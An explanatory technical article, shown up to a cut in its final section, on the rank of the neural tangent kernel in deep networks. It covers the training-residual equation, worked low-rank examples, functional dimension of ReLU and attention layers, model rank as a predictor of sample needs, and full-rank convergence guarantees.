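# The rank of the neural tangent kernel: what it measures in deep networks, and its use as a proxy for expressivity and trainability

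## The neural tangent kernel and the training equation it governs

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a neural network is a square matrix with one row and one column for each example in a dataset. Each entry measures how strongly a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the NTK in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it governs training from start to finish in infinitely wide networks. The rank of the NTK is the number of independent ways the outputs on the dataset can change when the weights change slightly.

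Some researchers treat the kernel's rank as a measure of how rich a set of functions a network can represent, while others use it to state a condition under which training must succeed. In work on networks that learn one task after another, a falling rank has served as a sign that the network is losing its ability to learn. A separate literature takes low rank as part of the reason networks do well on unseen data. All these uses are based on one equation for how a gradient step changes the network's errors.

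### A network and its training

A neural network is a function of an example x, such as the pixel values of an image, and a list w of P adjustable numbers called weights. It computes its output f(x; w) by alternating weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each weighted sum together with its nonlinearity is a unit, and the number of units in a layer is the layer's width.

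Training starts from random weights and a set of n examples, each with a target value. Suppose for now that every output is a single number. Stack the n outputs into a column f and the n targets into a column y. The difference r = f − y is the residual, and the squared loss is half the sum of its squared entries:

L = ½ (r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

The gradient of L is the list of its P derivatives, one for each weight. Each derivative is the rate at which L changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small positive number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. It then repeats this step with the gradient at the new weights.

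### The Jacobian and the kernel

The Jacobian J is the n × P matrix whose entry in row i and column p is the derivative of output i with respect to weight p. A small change Δ in the weights changes the outputs by approximately JΔ. The squared loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so by the chain rule its gradient is Jᵀr, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. The gradient is therefore a sum of the rows of J, each multiplied by the residual of its example.

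The neural tangent kernel is

K = JJᵀ

This matrix is n × n. Its entry K_ij is the inner product of rows i and j of the Jacobian, which is the product of the two outputs' derivatives with respect to each weight, summed over all the weights. A gradient step on example j alone changes output i by −ηK_ij r_j. When two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways, the entry is large, and correcting one output shifts the other. When their rows are perpendicular, the entry is zero, and a small step on one example leaves the other's output unchanged. A tutorial from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, explains that "tangent" refers to the linear approximation JΔ and "kernel" is the statistical term for a similarity score built from inner products.

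A classifier with C classes has C outputs per example, so its Jacobian has nC rows and K is an nC × nC matrix. The algebra below stays the same.

### What one gradient step does to the residual

One step of gradient descent changes the weights by Δ = −ηJᵀr. Put this into the approximation JΔ, and the outputs change by −ηJJᵀr, which is −ηKr. The targets do not move, so the residual changes by the same amount:

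r_new = r − ηKr = (I − ηK) r

Here I is the identity matrix. The equation is exact for linear regression because the outputs are linear functions of the weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, first derives it in that setting, then replaces the data matrix with the network's Jacobian. For a network, the equation leaves out terms of order η², which come from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights.

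Eigenvectors make the equation easy to read. Multiplying a column of numbers by a matrix generally changes its direction. An eigenvector of K is a nonzero column v that K merely rescales, so that Kv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because K is symmetric, it has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and any residual splits into a sum of components along them. None of the eigenvalues can be negative, since vᵀKv equals the squared length of Jᵀv. Now take a component of the residual of size c along v and apply the residual equation to it:

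(I − ηK) cv = cv − ηλcv = (1 − ηλ) cv

Each step multiplies each component by its own factor, 1 − ηλ, independently of the others. If K stays fixed for t steps, the factor is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. A component with ηλ = 0.5 halves at every step, while one with ηλ = 0.001 takes 693 steps to halve. If ηλ exceeds 2, the component flips sign and grows at each step, so the learning rate η must stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) reports that earlier experiments supported this limit.

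If λ = 0, the factor is 1, so that part of the residual does not shrink while K stays fixed, regardless of the learning rate or training time.

### Exact rank

The exact rank of K is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. It equals the largest number of linearly independent rows of J, meaning rows none of which is a weighted sum of the others. If Kv = 0 for some nonzero v, then the squared length of Jᵀv is zero, so the rows of J, weighted by the entries of v, sum to zero. A zero eigenvalue therefore corresponds to a linear dependence among the examples' gradients, and to first order, no small change in the weights can move the outputs in the direction v. The rank cannot exceed n or P, and K has full rank when its rank is n.

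A network with two weights is enough to see all this. Let f(x) = a·ReLU(bx), with a = 1 and b = 2, and take three examples:

| Input | Output | Derivative in a | Derivative in b | Target | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The two derivative columns form the Jacobian. The row for input 2 is twice the row for input 1, and the row for input −1 is zero because the ReLU unit is inactive there. So K has rank 1, although there are two weights and three examples. Its rows are (5, 10, 0), (10, 20, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The only nonzero eigenvalue is 25, with eigenvector (1, 2, 0), while (2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero.

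The residual (3, 1, −1) is the sum of (1, 2, 0), (2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). With η = 0.02, the factor for the eigenvalue 25 is 0.5, so the residual equation gives (2.5, 0, −1) after one step. The same step on the network itself changes a to 0.8 and b to 1.9, giving a true residual of (2.52, 0.04, −1). The small discrepancy comes from the curvature that the residual equation neglects. Further steps of this kind bring the residual towards (2, −1, −1), where it stays, at a loss of 3.

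The zero eigenvalues depend on the current weights and may not persist as the weights change. If b became negative, the unit would switch on for the input −1 and off for the other two, and the single nonzero entry of K would move. Because of rounding, a computer also rarely returns an eigenvalue of exactly zero for a large network, so researchers usually replace the exact rank with an effective rank, which is a count or score of the eigenvalues that are not negligibly small.

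### Infinitely wide networks

The residual equation describes one step. Predictions about a whole training run need K to stay nearly the same from step to step, and K depends on the weights, which training changes. The linearised regime, or lazy training, is training in which the weights move so little that K stays nearly constant. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, study it through a linearised network, which replaces the outputs with their straight-line approximation at the initial weights:

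f_lin(w) = f(w₀) + J₀ (w − w₀)

The linearized model's Jacobian is J₀ for every w, so the residual equation holds exactly at every step. In the limit of very small steps, the component of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−ηλt), the continuous version of (1 − ηλ)ᵗ.

RBC Borealis explains why a wide network stays close to its linear approximation, using a network with a single hidden layer of D units whose output is scaled by 1/√D. Each weight moves by order 1/√D over the whole of training. As D grows, the second derivatives of the output also shrink in proportion to 1/√D, while the length of the gradient stays roughly the same. The gradient is therefore large enough for a very wide network to fit the data with a tiny change to each weight, and the output has so little curvature over that distance that the linear approximation remains accurate.

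Jacot and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks of any depth, the NTK at random initialisation converges to a deterministic kernel as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity. This limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In the same limit, the NTK stays constant over any fixed length of training time.

The proof scales each layer by one over the square root of its width and sends the widths to infinity one layer after another. The part about training also assumes that the total size of the training signal stays bounded, as it does for squared loss, and that the nonlinearity is smooth with a bounded second derivative. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, but Jacot and colleagues thought it was probably unnecessary and used ReLU in their own experiments.

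They also proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite if the inputs lie on the unit sphere, the network has at least one hidden layer and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial. On any finite set of distinct inputs from the sphere, the kernel matrix then has only positive eigenvalues, so it has full rank, and gradient descent with small enough steps drives the squared loss to zero. Some condition on the inputs or the architecture is necessary because a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output whenever its input doubles. The inputs 1 and 2 in the table above would therefore give dependent rows at any width.

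Even when the kernel has full rank, some components can be learned much faster than others. Jacot and colleagues used a network of width 10,000 to approximate the infinite-width limit and computed the kernel's three largest eigenvalues on 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, obtaining 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading component, which is nearly a constant shift of all the outputs, therefore decays about 42 times as fast as the next one.

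### The kernel of an actual network

Lee and colleagues call JJᵀ the "empirical" tangent kernel when it is computed from a finite-width network at its current weights, and most measurements of NTK rank are of this matrix. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) describes it as random, because it depends on the initial draw of the weights, and as changing during training. To first order in the learning rate, it still completely determines the training dynamics. The residual equation therefore holds as well for a narrow network as for a wide one over the next small step, but the narrow network's kernel may not stay constant afterwards.

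The kernel drifts less in wider networks. In an experiment by Jacot and colleagues with networks of depth four, 200 steps of training visibly inflated the kernel at width 500 and left it almost unchanged at width 10,000. Lee and colleagues proved that, below a threshold learning rate, a wide network's trajectory stays close to that of its linearised version, with a gap of order one over the square root of the width. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. As width increased, the relative change in the kernel fell nearly in proportion to one over the width, faster than the theoretical bound.

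A finite network's empirical kernel can lack full rank even when the limiting kernel has it. A network with P weights has a kernel of rank at most P, and redundancy among the weights can keep the rank below P. The weights in the two-weight example are redundant because only the product ab affects the outputs while b is positive. The limiting kernel is an average over infinitely many random units, so this bound does not apply to it. A proof that a particular finite network has a full-rank kernel has to show that the network is wide enough for the full-rank result to carry over on the given data.

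The width factors in the 2018 proof are a scaling convention that multiplies the columns of J by positive constants. This changes the eigenvalues of K but not its exact rank, because it cannot change whether rows of J are linearly independent. Karakida and colleagues work out how much the eigenvalues change.

### Three matrices with the same rank

Reversing the order of multiplication gives JᵀJ, a matrix with P rows and columns, one for each weight. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K. To see this, suppose JJᵀv = λv with λ above zero, and let u = Jᵀv. Then

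JᵀJu = Jᵀ(JJᵀv) = λJᵀv = λu

so u is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. It is not zero, because its squared length is λ times that of v. The same argument runs in the other direction, and it keeps perpendicular eigenvectors perpendicular, so repeated eigenvalues match in number too. *Neural Spectrum Alignment* (2019) points out what the pairing means for training: moving the weights along u moves the outputs along v. In the two-weight example JᵀJ has rows (20, 10) and (10, 5), with eigenvalues 25 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction (1, −2), in which a rises, b falls twice as fast, and their product stays put to first order.

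The number of zero eigenvalues is n minus the rank for K and P minus the rank for JᵀJ. When a network is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than outputs to fit, JᵀJ always has zero eigenvalues, and usually a great many, even if K has full rank. The non-null subspaces of the two matrices have equal dimension, and J maps the one for JᵀJ onto the one for K. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) describes the matrices as sharing "the same non-null subspace", which cannot be literally right, because the subspace for JᵀJ consists of changes to the weights and the one for K consists of changes to the outputs.

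JᵀJ is familiar in other fields under other names. In optimisation it is the Gauss-Newton matrix, one part of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For squared loss,

Hessian = JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ ∇²fᵢ

where ∇²fᵢ holds the second derivatives of output i. The second term vanishes when the residual does, so the two matrices agree at a perfect fit, as *TorchNTK* (2022), which presents a software library for computing these kernels, also notes. Away from a perfect fit the Hessian can have a different rank from K.

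The same matrix appears in statistics as the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast a model's predicted probabilities change as its parameters change. For regression, each output is treated as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. Karakida and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix is then JᵀJ divided by the number of examples, so it has the same rank as JᵀJ. For squared loss, the NTK, the Fisher matrix and the Gauss-Newton matrix therefore all have the same rank, and a finding about the rank of one applies to the others.

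The empirical Fisher matrix is an exception. It uses the labels in the dataset, whereas the true Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*). For squared loss, using the dataset's labels multiplies each example's contribution by its squared residual. An example that the network fits perfectly therefore contributes nothing, and the matrix's rank can fall while the NTK's rank does not. Karakida and colleagues instead use "empirical" for a Fisher matrix that averages over a finite sample of inputs, and theirs does have the NTK's rank.

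### Cross-entropy loss

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the C outputs for an example into probabilities p that add up to 1, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the outputs is p − y, where y now has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. One gradient step therefore changes the outputs by −ηK(p − y), where K is the same as before and the error is now measured in probabilities.

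The error itself follows a more complicated rule, because a change in the outputs reaches the probabilities through the softmax. To first order, the change in p is the change in the outputs multiplied by a matrix Q, which has one block for each example:

Q_block = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The update becomes (I − ηQK)(p − y). Since Q depends on the current probabilities, the shrinking factors change from step to step even when K does not.

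Q also enters the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices, which become JᵀQJ. Dangel and colleagues show that the two matrices are still equal, and *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) explains that this is because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label. Their rank can now be lower than the NTK's, because adding the same number to all C outputs of an example leaves its probabilities unchanged, so each block of Q has rank at most C − 1. For 128 images in ten classes, JᵀQJ has rank at most 1,152, while K can have rank up to 1,280.

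Training widens the gap between the two matrices, because every entry of Q approaches zero as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Karakida and colleagues trained a three-layer network of width 2,000 on 100 artificial examples in two classes. During training, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with Q fell towards zero, while that of the matrix without Q stayed the same. The exact rank of JᵀQJ need not change, because softmax probabilities never quite reach 0 or 1. But the number of its eigenvalues above a fixed threshold would fall as the classifier grew more confident, even if the NTK did not change.

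## Rank as a measure of what a network can express

Expressivity is the range of functions a network can represent. The argument for measuring it by the rank of the NTK starts from JΔ, the linear approximation to the change in the network's outputs when its weights change by Δ. As Δ varies, JΔ fills a linear space whose dimension is the rank of K. If the rank is 40, that space has 40 dimensions, even if the network has a billion weights.

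### Counting output directions

An example is the network f(x) = vwx, which has two weights, v and w, and is trained on the inputs 1 and 2, both with target 1. The derivative of the output is wx with respect to v and vx with respect to w, so the rows of J are (w, v) and (2w, 2v). The rows of K are then (s, 2s) and (2s, 4s), where s = v² + w². K has rank 1 unless both weights are zero. Its nonzero eigenvalue is 5s, with eigenvector (1, 2).

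The outputs are (vw, 2vw), so they are always a multiple of (1, 2). Write c for the product vw. The sum of squared residuals is

(c − 1)² + (2c − 1)²

and its derivative, 10c − 6, vanishes at c = 0.6. The best available outputs are (0.6, 1.2), which leave a residual of (−0.4, 0.2) and a squared residual of 0.2. This residual is a multiple of (2, −1), the eigenvector of K with eigenvalue zero, so no amount of training removes it.

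Adding weights helps only if it raises the rank. The networks f(x) = uvwx and f(x) = vwx + u both have three weights. The first network's kernel still has rank 1, and its best squared residual is still 0.2. The second network's Jacobian has rows (w, v, 1) and (2w, 2v, 1), which are independent unless v and w are both zero, so its kernel otherwise has rank 2. It fits both targets exactly with u = 1 and vw = 0. In these cases, the rank is a better measure of what the network can express than the number of weights.

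The link between rank and reachable outputs also holds beyond first order if the rank is constant. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, states as a theorem that if the rank equals r throughout a region of weight space, nearby weights in that region produce outputs that form an r-dimensional surface. Without constant rank, the link can fail. At v = w = 0, the kernel of the two-weight network has rank 0, yet weights arbitrarily close to that point produce nonzero outputs, because the product vw is a second-order effect there and the Jacobian captures only first-order effects.

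### Functional dimension

The rank of K depends on the dataset as well as the network. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, remove the dependence on the data by taking the largest rank over all finite sets of inputs at which the output is a smooth function of the weights. They call this maximum the functional dimension of the network at its current weights. Their batch functional dimension for a particular set of inputs is the rank of the NTK on those inputs. Since J has only P columns, P well-chosen inputs are always enough to reach the maximum.

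Their main example is a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output, which also passes through a ReLU:

f(x) = ReLU(u₁ReLU(a₁x + b₁) + u₂ReLU(a₂x + b₂) + c)

It has seven weights, counting the constants b₁, b₂ and c. Grigsby and colleagues set a₁ = 2, b₁ = −5, a₂ = −1, b₂ = 4 and the other three to 1. The first hidden unit is then active for x above 2.5 and the second for x below 4, so the graph has three straight pieces. The derivatives of the output on each piece are:

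| Piece | Output | a₁ | b₁ | u₁ | a₂ | b₂ | u₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 2.5 | 5 − x | 0 | 0 | 0 | x | 1 | 4 − x | 1 |
| 2.5 < x < 4 | x | x | 1 | 2x − 5 | x | 1 | 4 − x | 1 |
| x > 4 | 2x − 4 | x | 1 | 2x − 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On every piece, the u₁ column is twice the a₁ column minus five times the b₁ column, and the u₂ column is four times the b₂ column minus the a₂ column. Two of the seven columns are therefore redundant on any dataset, so the rank cannot exceed 5. The inputs 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 give rank 5. If every input is below 2.5, the rank is at most 2, however many examples there are, because the inputs all fall on a single straight piece and only its slope and height can be adjusted.

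The graph has five independently adjustable quantities: the two outer slopes, the positions of the two bends and the overall height. The middle slope can't be adjusted separately because it is always the sum of the outer two, here 1 = −1 + 2.

The redundant columns come from a symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing its outgoing weights by that number cancels the change. Each hidden unit therefore has one direction in weight space that leaves the network's function unchanged and adds nothing to the rank. Grigsby and colleagues prove that the functional dimension of a fully connected ReLU network is at most P minus the number of hidden units, and that networks whose layers narrow from input to output can reach this bound.

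Inactive units lower the dimension further. Suppose that in the same network a₁, b₁, u₁, b₂ and c are negative while a₂ and u₂ are positive. The first hidden unit is active only for some negative inputs. The sum is already below zero there and the unit lowers it further, so the final ReLU still returns zero. The function is therefore zero up to a bend and then rises in a straight line. The position of the bend and the slope of the line determine the function, so the functional dimension is 2, and a five-dimensional set of weights around this point gives the same function.

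In deeper networks, a unit can be inactive for every input, which makes all the columns of J for its weights zero. Grigsby and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a network has at least one such unit when its weights are drawn symmetrically around zero. The bound is about 4% for ten layers of ten units and below 0.02% for twenty layers of twenty units. This source of lost rank may be small for wide networks at initialisation.

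### The dimension of attention

Attention layers, the central component of transformers, have larger symmetries. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence, transformed by a value matrix. The weights depend on scores computed from a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, but only through the product W_KᵀW_Q. If the two matrices have a rows each, multiplying W_K by any invertible a × a matrix C and W_Q by the inverse transpose of C leaves this product unchanged. This symmetry lowers the maximum possible rank by a².

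Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, computed the dimension of the set of functions that self-attention layers can represent. Most of their proofs concern "lightning" attention, which omits the softmax normalisation of the attention scores and so makes the network a polynomial. For deep networks with softmax, they conjectured a formula and tested it by computing the rank of the Jacobian at random weights on 250 random inputs, which equals the rank of the NTK on those inputs. The measured rank matched the formula for two-layer networks at every width from 3 to 10. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, has since proved the conjecture.

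If all the matrices are d × d, a network with l layers has 3ld² weights, but the formula gives its set of functions a dimension of only (l + 1)d². The query–key symmetry removes d² dimensions for each layer. Each pair of neighbouring layers removes another d², because the second layer can undo an invertible matrix applied to the output of the first. Henry and colleagues say that the number of weights exceeds the dimension by 50%. That is correct for a single layer, but by their own definitions the ratio of weights to dimension approaches 3 as the number of layers grows.

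These networks have one attention head per layer, whereas most transformers use several, each with its own smaller query, key and value matrices. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists the symmetries of a multi-head layer: each head has one invertible matrix between its queries and keys and another between its values and the output matrix, and the heads can be reordered. Reorderings are discrete, so they remove no directions. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that, for almost all weights, two multi-head layers compute the same function only if one of these symmetries relates them.

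The loss can then be counted exactly. With embedding size E and H heads of size E/H, the layer has 4E² weights, and each of its 2H invertible matrices removes (E/H)² directions, for a total of 2E²/H. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, expresses this as a redundant share of 1/(2H), which is half of the weights with one head and about 4% with twelve. Morrow suggests that part of the benefit of multiple heads may come from having fewer redundant weights.

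### Rank as a prediction of how much data a network needs

If rank measures the effective number of parameters, it should predict how many examples a network needs to recover a function. *Linear Stability Hypothesis and Rank Stratification for Nonlinear Models* (2022) proposes a way to make this prediction, and *Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) develops it further.

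The model rank at given weights is the number of linearly independent functions among the derivatives ∂f/∂w₁, …, ∂f/∂w_P. This is the same quantity as the functional dimension, but defined for any differentiable model. Different weights can represent the same function with different ranks, so the model rank of a function is defined as the smallest rank among all the weights that represent it. Rank stratification sorts the functions a model can represent by their model rank.

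The prediction is based on the model being almost linear, with R effective unknowns, close to weights with rank R. A linear problem with R unknowns generally needs R examples. *Linear Stability Hypothesis and Rank Stratification for Nonlinear Models* proves a version of this for the linearised problem. It also hypothesises, with support from experiments, that nonlinear training tends to favour solutions that the linearised problem determines uniquely.

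The rank can distinguish models that represent exactly the same functions, such as the linear model θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and the product model θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂θ₃x₂. The linear model has rank 3 everywhere, but the product model has rank 2 when θ₂ = θ₃ = 0, so functions without an x₂ term have model rank 2. Zhang and colleagues trained both by gradient descent from small random weights, averaging over 100 runs. The linear model needed three examples for every target, while the product model needed only two to recover 1, x₁ and 1 + x₁, which have no x₂ term.

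They ran a more demanding test on matrix completion, in which a model has to fill in a matrix from some of its entries. The model is a product AB of two 4 × 4 matrices, with 32 weights in total. For a d × d target matrix of matrix rank r, the model rank is

2rd − r²

which gives 7, 12, 15 and 16 for target matrices of rank 1, 2, 3 and 4. With small initial weights, the average error on the complete matrix fell almost to zero at exactly these numbers of observed entries.

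The choice of entries also matters. Eight entries from the first two rows contain no information about the other rows, and at a rank-1 target the NTK on those eight entries has rank 5, short of the 7 required. The 2022 work tested sequences of entries designed to make the rank on the observed entries reach the model rank later, and recovery came correspondingly later. This is good evidence that the rank, not simply the number of examples, determines when recovery becomes possible in this model.

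For a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and no bias terms, a function that requires a minimum of k hidden units has model rank k(d + 1), where d is the number of inputs. Adding more hidden units to the network does not change this rank. In experiments with a target function that requires three hidden units, carefully tuned networks of many widths needed close to the predicted number of examples to learn the target, often far fewer than their number of weights.

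The same calculation shows how the predicted number of examples needed depends on the architecture. For a function that a convolutional network can represent with a single 3 × 3 filter on a 28 × 28 image, the prediction is 685 examples for the convolutional network, 6,760 for a network with the same local connections but no weight sharing between positions, and 530,660 for a fully connected network.

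Zhang and colleagues describe these numbers as best cases. Larger initial weights raised the number of examples needed for matrix completion well above the model rank. In a related model for sparse linear functions with k nonzero coefficients out of d, the model rank is k, but the known guarantee for training from small weights requires on the order of k log d examples. They found the exact agreement with 4 × 4 matrices and very small models, and for deeper networks they have only an upper bound on the model rank.

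### Local rank and global expressivity

The evidence so far concerns functions near particular weights. Expressivity usually refers to all the functions a network can represent with any weights. One measure of it is the number of linear pieces in the graph of a ReLU network. A model can have very low rank at all weights and still be extremely expressive in this global sense.

The standard example of a model with low NTK rank but high expressivity is f(x) = sin(θx). It has a single parameter θ, so its Jacobian has one column and its NTK has rank at most 1 on every dataset and at every value of θ. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, and it is infinite for the classifiers given by the sign of sin(θx).

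To see why, take the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, up to n of them, and choose any pattern of signs. Let b_j be 1 if the output on the j-th input should be negative and 0 if it should be positive, and set

θ = π(1 + 10b₁ + 100b₂ + … + 10ⁿb_n)

Multiplying θ by the j-th input, 10⁻ʲ, gives π times the sum of an even whole number, b_j and a fraction between 0 and 0.12. The even number does not affect the sine, so the sine is positive if b_j = 0 and negative if b_j = 1, as required. For the signs minus, plus, minus on three inputs, θ = 1011π, and the products are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π.

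As θ varies, the outputs on n inputs trace a curve in n-dimensional space. The curve is one-dimensional at every point, but it passes through all 2ⁿ combinations of signs. A linear model with ten independent features has rank 10 on ten suitable inputs and a VC dimension of 10. Its NTK has a higher rank than the one-parameter model's, even though the linear model is less expressive.

Henry and colleagues call the dimension of a network's function space the natural continuous analogue of the VC dimension and say that it controls the number of examples required for learning. The sine model shows that the dimension cannot control this number for every family of functions.

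It is more plausible for the networks they study, which are polynomials in their weights. A polynomial of degree k in a single weight changes sign at most k times, so n such outputs can produce at most nk + 1 patterns of nonzero signs, which is less than 2ⁿ once n is large. Grigsby and colleagues prove that ReLU networks are also made of finitely many polynomial pieces, so a similar limit applies to them. But the limit depends on the degree and the number of pieces, which can grow with depth, and the rank does not measure either.

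The rank can differ between two settings of the weights that compute the same function. The two-weight network vwx outputs zero everywhere both at v = w = 0, where its kernel has rank 0, and at v = 0, w = 1, where its kernel has rank 1. Grigsby and colleagues found the same behaviour in ReLU networks. Because the rank depends on the weights in this way, Zhang and colleagues define the rank of a function as the minimum over all weights that compute it.

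### Rank near its limits

On 1,000 examples with one output each, the rank cannot exceed 1,000. A network with 10,000 weights and one with 10 million may both reach that value, and memorisation theorems guarantee that sufficiently wide networks do so under suitable conditions. The rank then does not show which network is more expressive, although the two may behave very differently on other inputs.

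Functional dimension avoids this ceiling by allowing any number of inputs, but it comes close to counting weights. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and 10 outputs has 266,610 weights. Grigsby and colleagues proved a bound that subtracts 400, one for each hidden unit, leaving 266,210. The corresponding reduction for a multi-head attention layer with twelve heads is about 4%. When networks attain such bounds, their order by functional dimension is nearly the same as their order by size.

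Trained networks on real data can fall between these extremes. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) reports experiments in which the batch functional dimension correlated with the complexity of the learning task and could reach its maximum on corrupted or highly random inputs. In such cases, rank reflects both the network and the data, so a comparison between architectures has to use the same data and training procedure.

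Exact rank also counts directions fully even if they barely affect the outputs. Konda studied deep single-head attention as all the query and key matrices shrink towards zero. If they shrink by a factor of 10, some singular values of J (the square roots of the eigenvalues of K) fall by a factor of about 10 for the first layer, 10⁵ for the second and 10¹⁷ for the third. The exact rank stays the same, but the third layer's contribution would be hard to detect in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which carries about 16 digits.

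For this reason, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) argue in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* that exact redundancy is too narrow a concept. They instead count the directions needed to recover a trained network's performance. They compute the eigenvectors of a matrix that, for squared loss, is JᵀJ divided by the number of examples. They then keep only the part of the trained weights, or of their change since initialisation, that lies along the leading k eigenvectors. The "behavioral recovery rank" is the smallest k that restores a chosen level of performance.

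In one experiment, networks of different widths learned to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Up to the teacher's width, each additional hidden unit raised the recovery rank by 10.8 on average. Beyond that width, each unit raised it by only 1.7, even though each added 21 weights. On MNIST, however, the recovery rank kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of weights, while remaining a small fraction of it. The recovery rank therefore describes how much of a network a task uses, which can be much less than the network could express.

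### What training can use first

Defenders of the local reading can reply that training never has the whole function space available at once. Gradient descent starts from particular weights, and the gradient Jᵀr is a combination of the rows of J. Grigsby and colleagues point out that each update therefore lies in a space of weight changes whose dimension is at most the rank on the training set. In the linearised regime, where J stays nearly constant, every update lies in the same space, so training can use only the local expressivity.

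The sine model supports this reply. Suppose training starts at θ = π and the desired labels are those produced by θ = 1011π. Between the two values, the output on the input 0.1 goes through about fifty cycles, so the loss rises and falls repeatedly. Gradient descent with small steps would settle in a nearby local minimum and fail to reach the desired labels, even though the model can represent them.

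The reply is weaker once the weights move far enough for J to change. Lok added 36 blocks to a transformer, which increased the number of weights from 253 million to 857 million. Each new block had a gate, a single weight that multiplied the block's output. The gates started at zero so that the enlarged network computed the same function as before. With the gates at zero, the derivative of the outputs with respect to every weight inside the new blocks was also zero. Of the 604 million new weights, only the 36 gates could change the outputs, so the new weights added at most 36 to the rank. Once the gates move away from zero, the weights inside the blocks also begin to affect the outputs, so the initial increase in rank greatly understates what the new blocks can eventually contribute.

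Lok also measured the gates' contribution after further training on other kinds of text. It was still 36, although the model's perplexity on its original text, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, had risen from 28 to 481. The measurement covered only the gate columns, so it could not have exceeded 36, and Lok checked their independence from the older weights against only 64 sampled directions. The result still illustrates his theorem that rank gives the number of directions in which a function can change but does not determine which function the network computes.

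Matrix completion shows most clearly why the starting rank can be uninformative. For 4 × 4 matrices, random initial matrices A and B are almost certainly invertible, so the model rank there is 16 whatever the target. On seven observed entries, the initial NTK has rank 7 whether the target has matrix rank 1 or 4. Yet training recovers the rank-1 target from seven suitable entries and needs all sixteen for the rank-4 target. The model rank at the target, where training should end, predicts this difference.

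## Full rank as a guarantee that gradient descent will fit the data

When K has full rank on the training set, a small change in the weights can move the outputs in any direction, so any nonzero residual can be reduced. From 2018 onwards, researchers used this to prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss. Such a proof has to show that the smallest eigenvalue of K, written λ_min, is positive at the initial weights and stays bounded away from zero as the weights change.

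### How a positive smallest eigenvalue drives the loss to zero

For very small steps, the residual equation becomes dr/dt = −Kr, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The squared length of the residual then changes at the rate −2rᵀKr. If every eigenvalue of K is at least λ, then rᵀKr is at least λ|r|². If this holds throughout training,

|r(t)|² ≤ e^(−2λt) |r(0)|²

With λ = 0.5, the squared residual falls to a millionth of its initial value by about t = 14.

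The same conclusion follows from the gradient, whose squared length |Jᵀr|² = rᵀKr is at least 2λ_min L for the squared loss L. Wherever K has full rank, the gradient is zero only if the loss is zero, so training cannot settle there at a local minimum or saddle point with nonzero loss.

Neither inequality involves the targets, so the guarantee covers random labels as well as correct ones. It does not cover a dataset that contains the same input twice with different targets, because the repeated input gives two identical rows of J, and K does not have full rank.

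### Why wide networks keep the kernel at full rank

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that the eigenvalue condition lasts for the whole of training in a sufficiently wide ReLU network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = (a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_mReLU(w_m·x)) / √m

Each output weight a is fixed at a random choice of +1 or −1. Gradient descent trains the vectors w, which start as standard normal vectors. All inputs have length 1. The entry K_ij is then x_i·x_j times the share of the m units that are active on both inputs.

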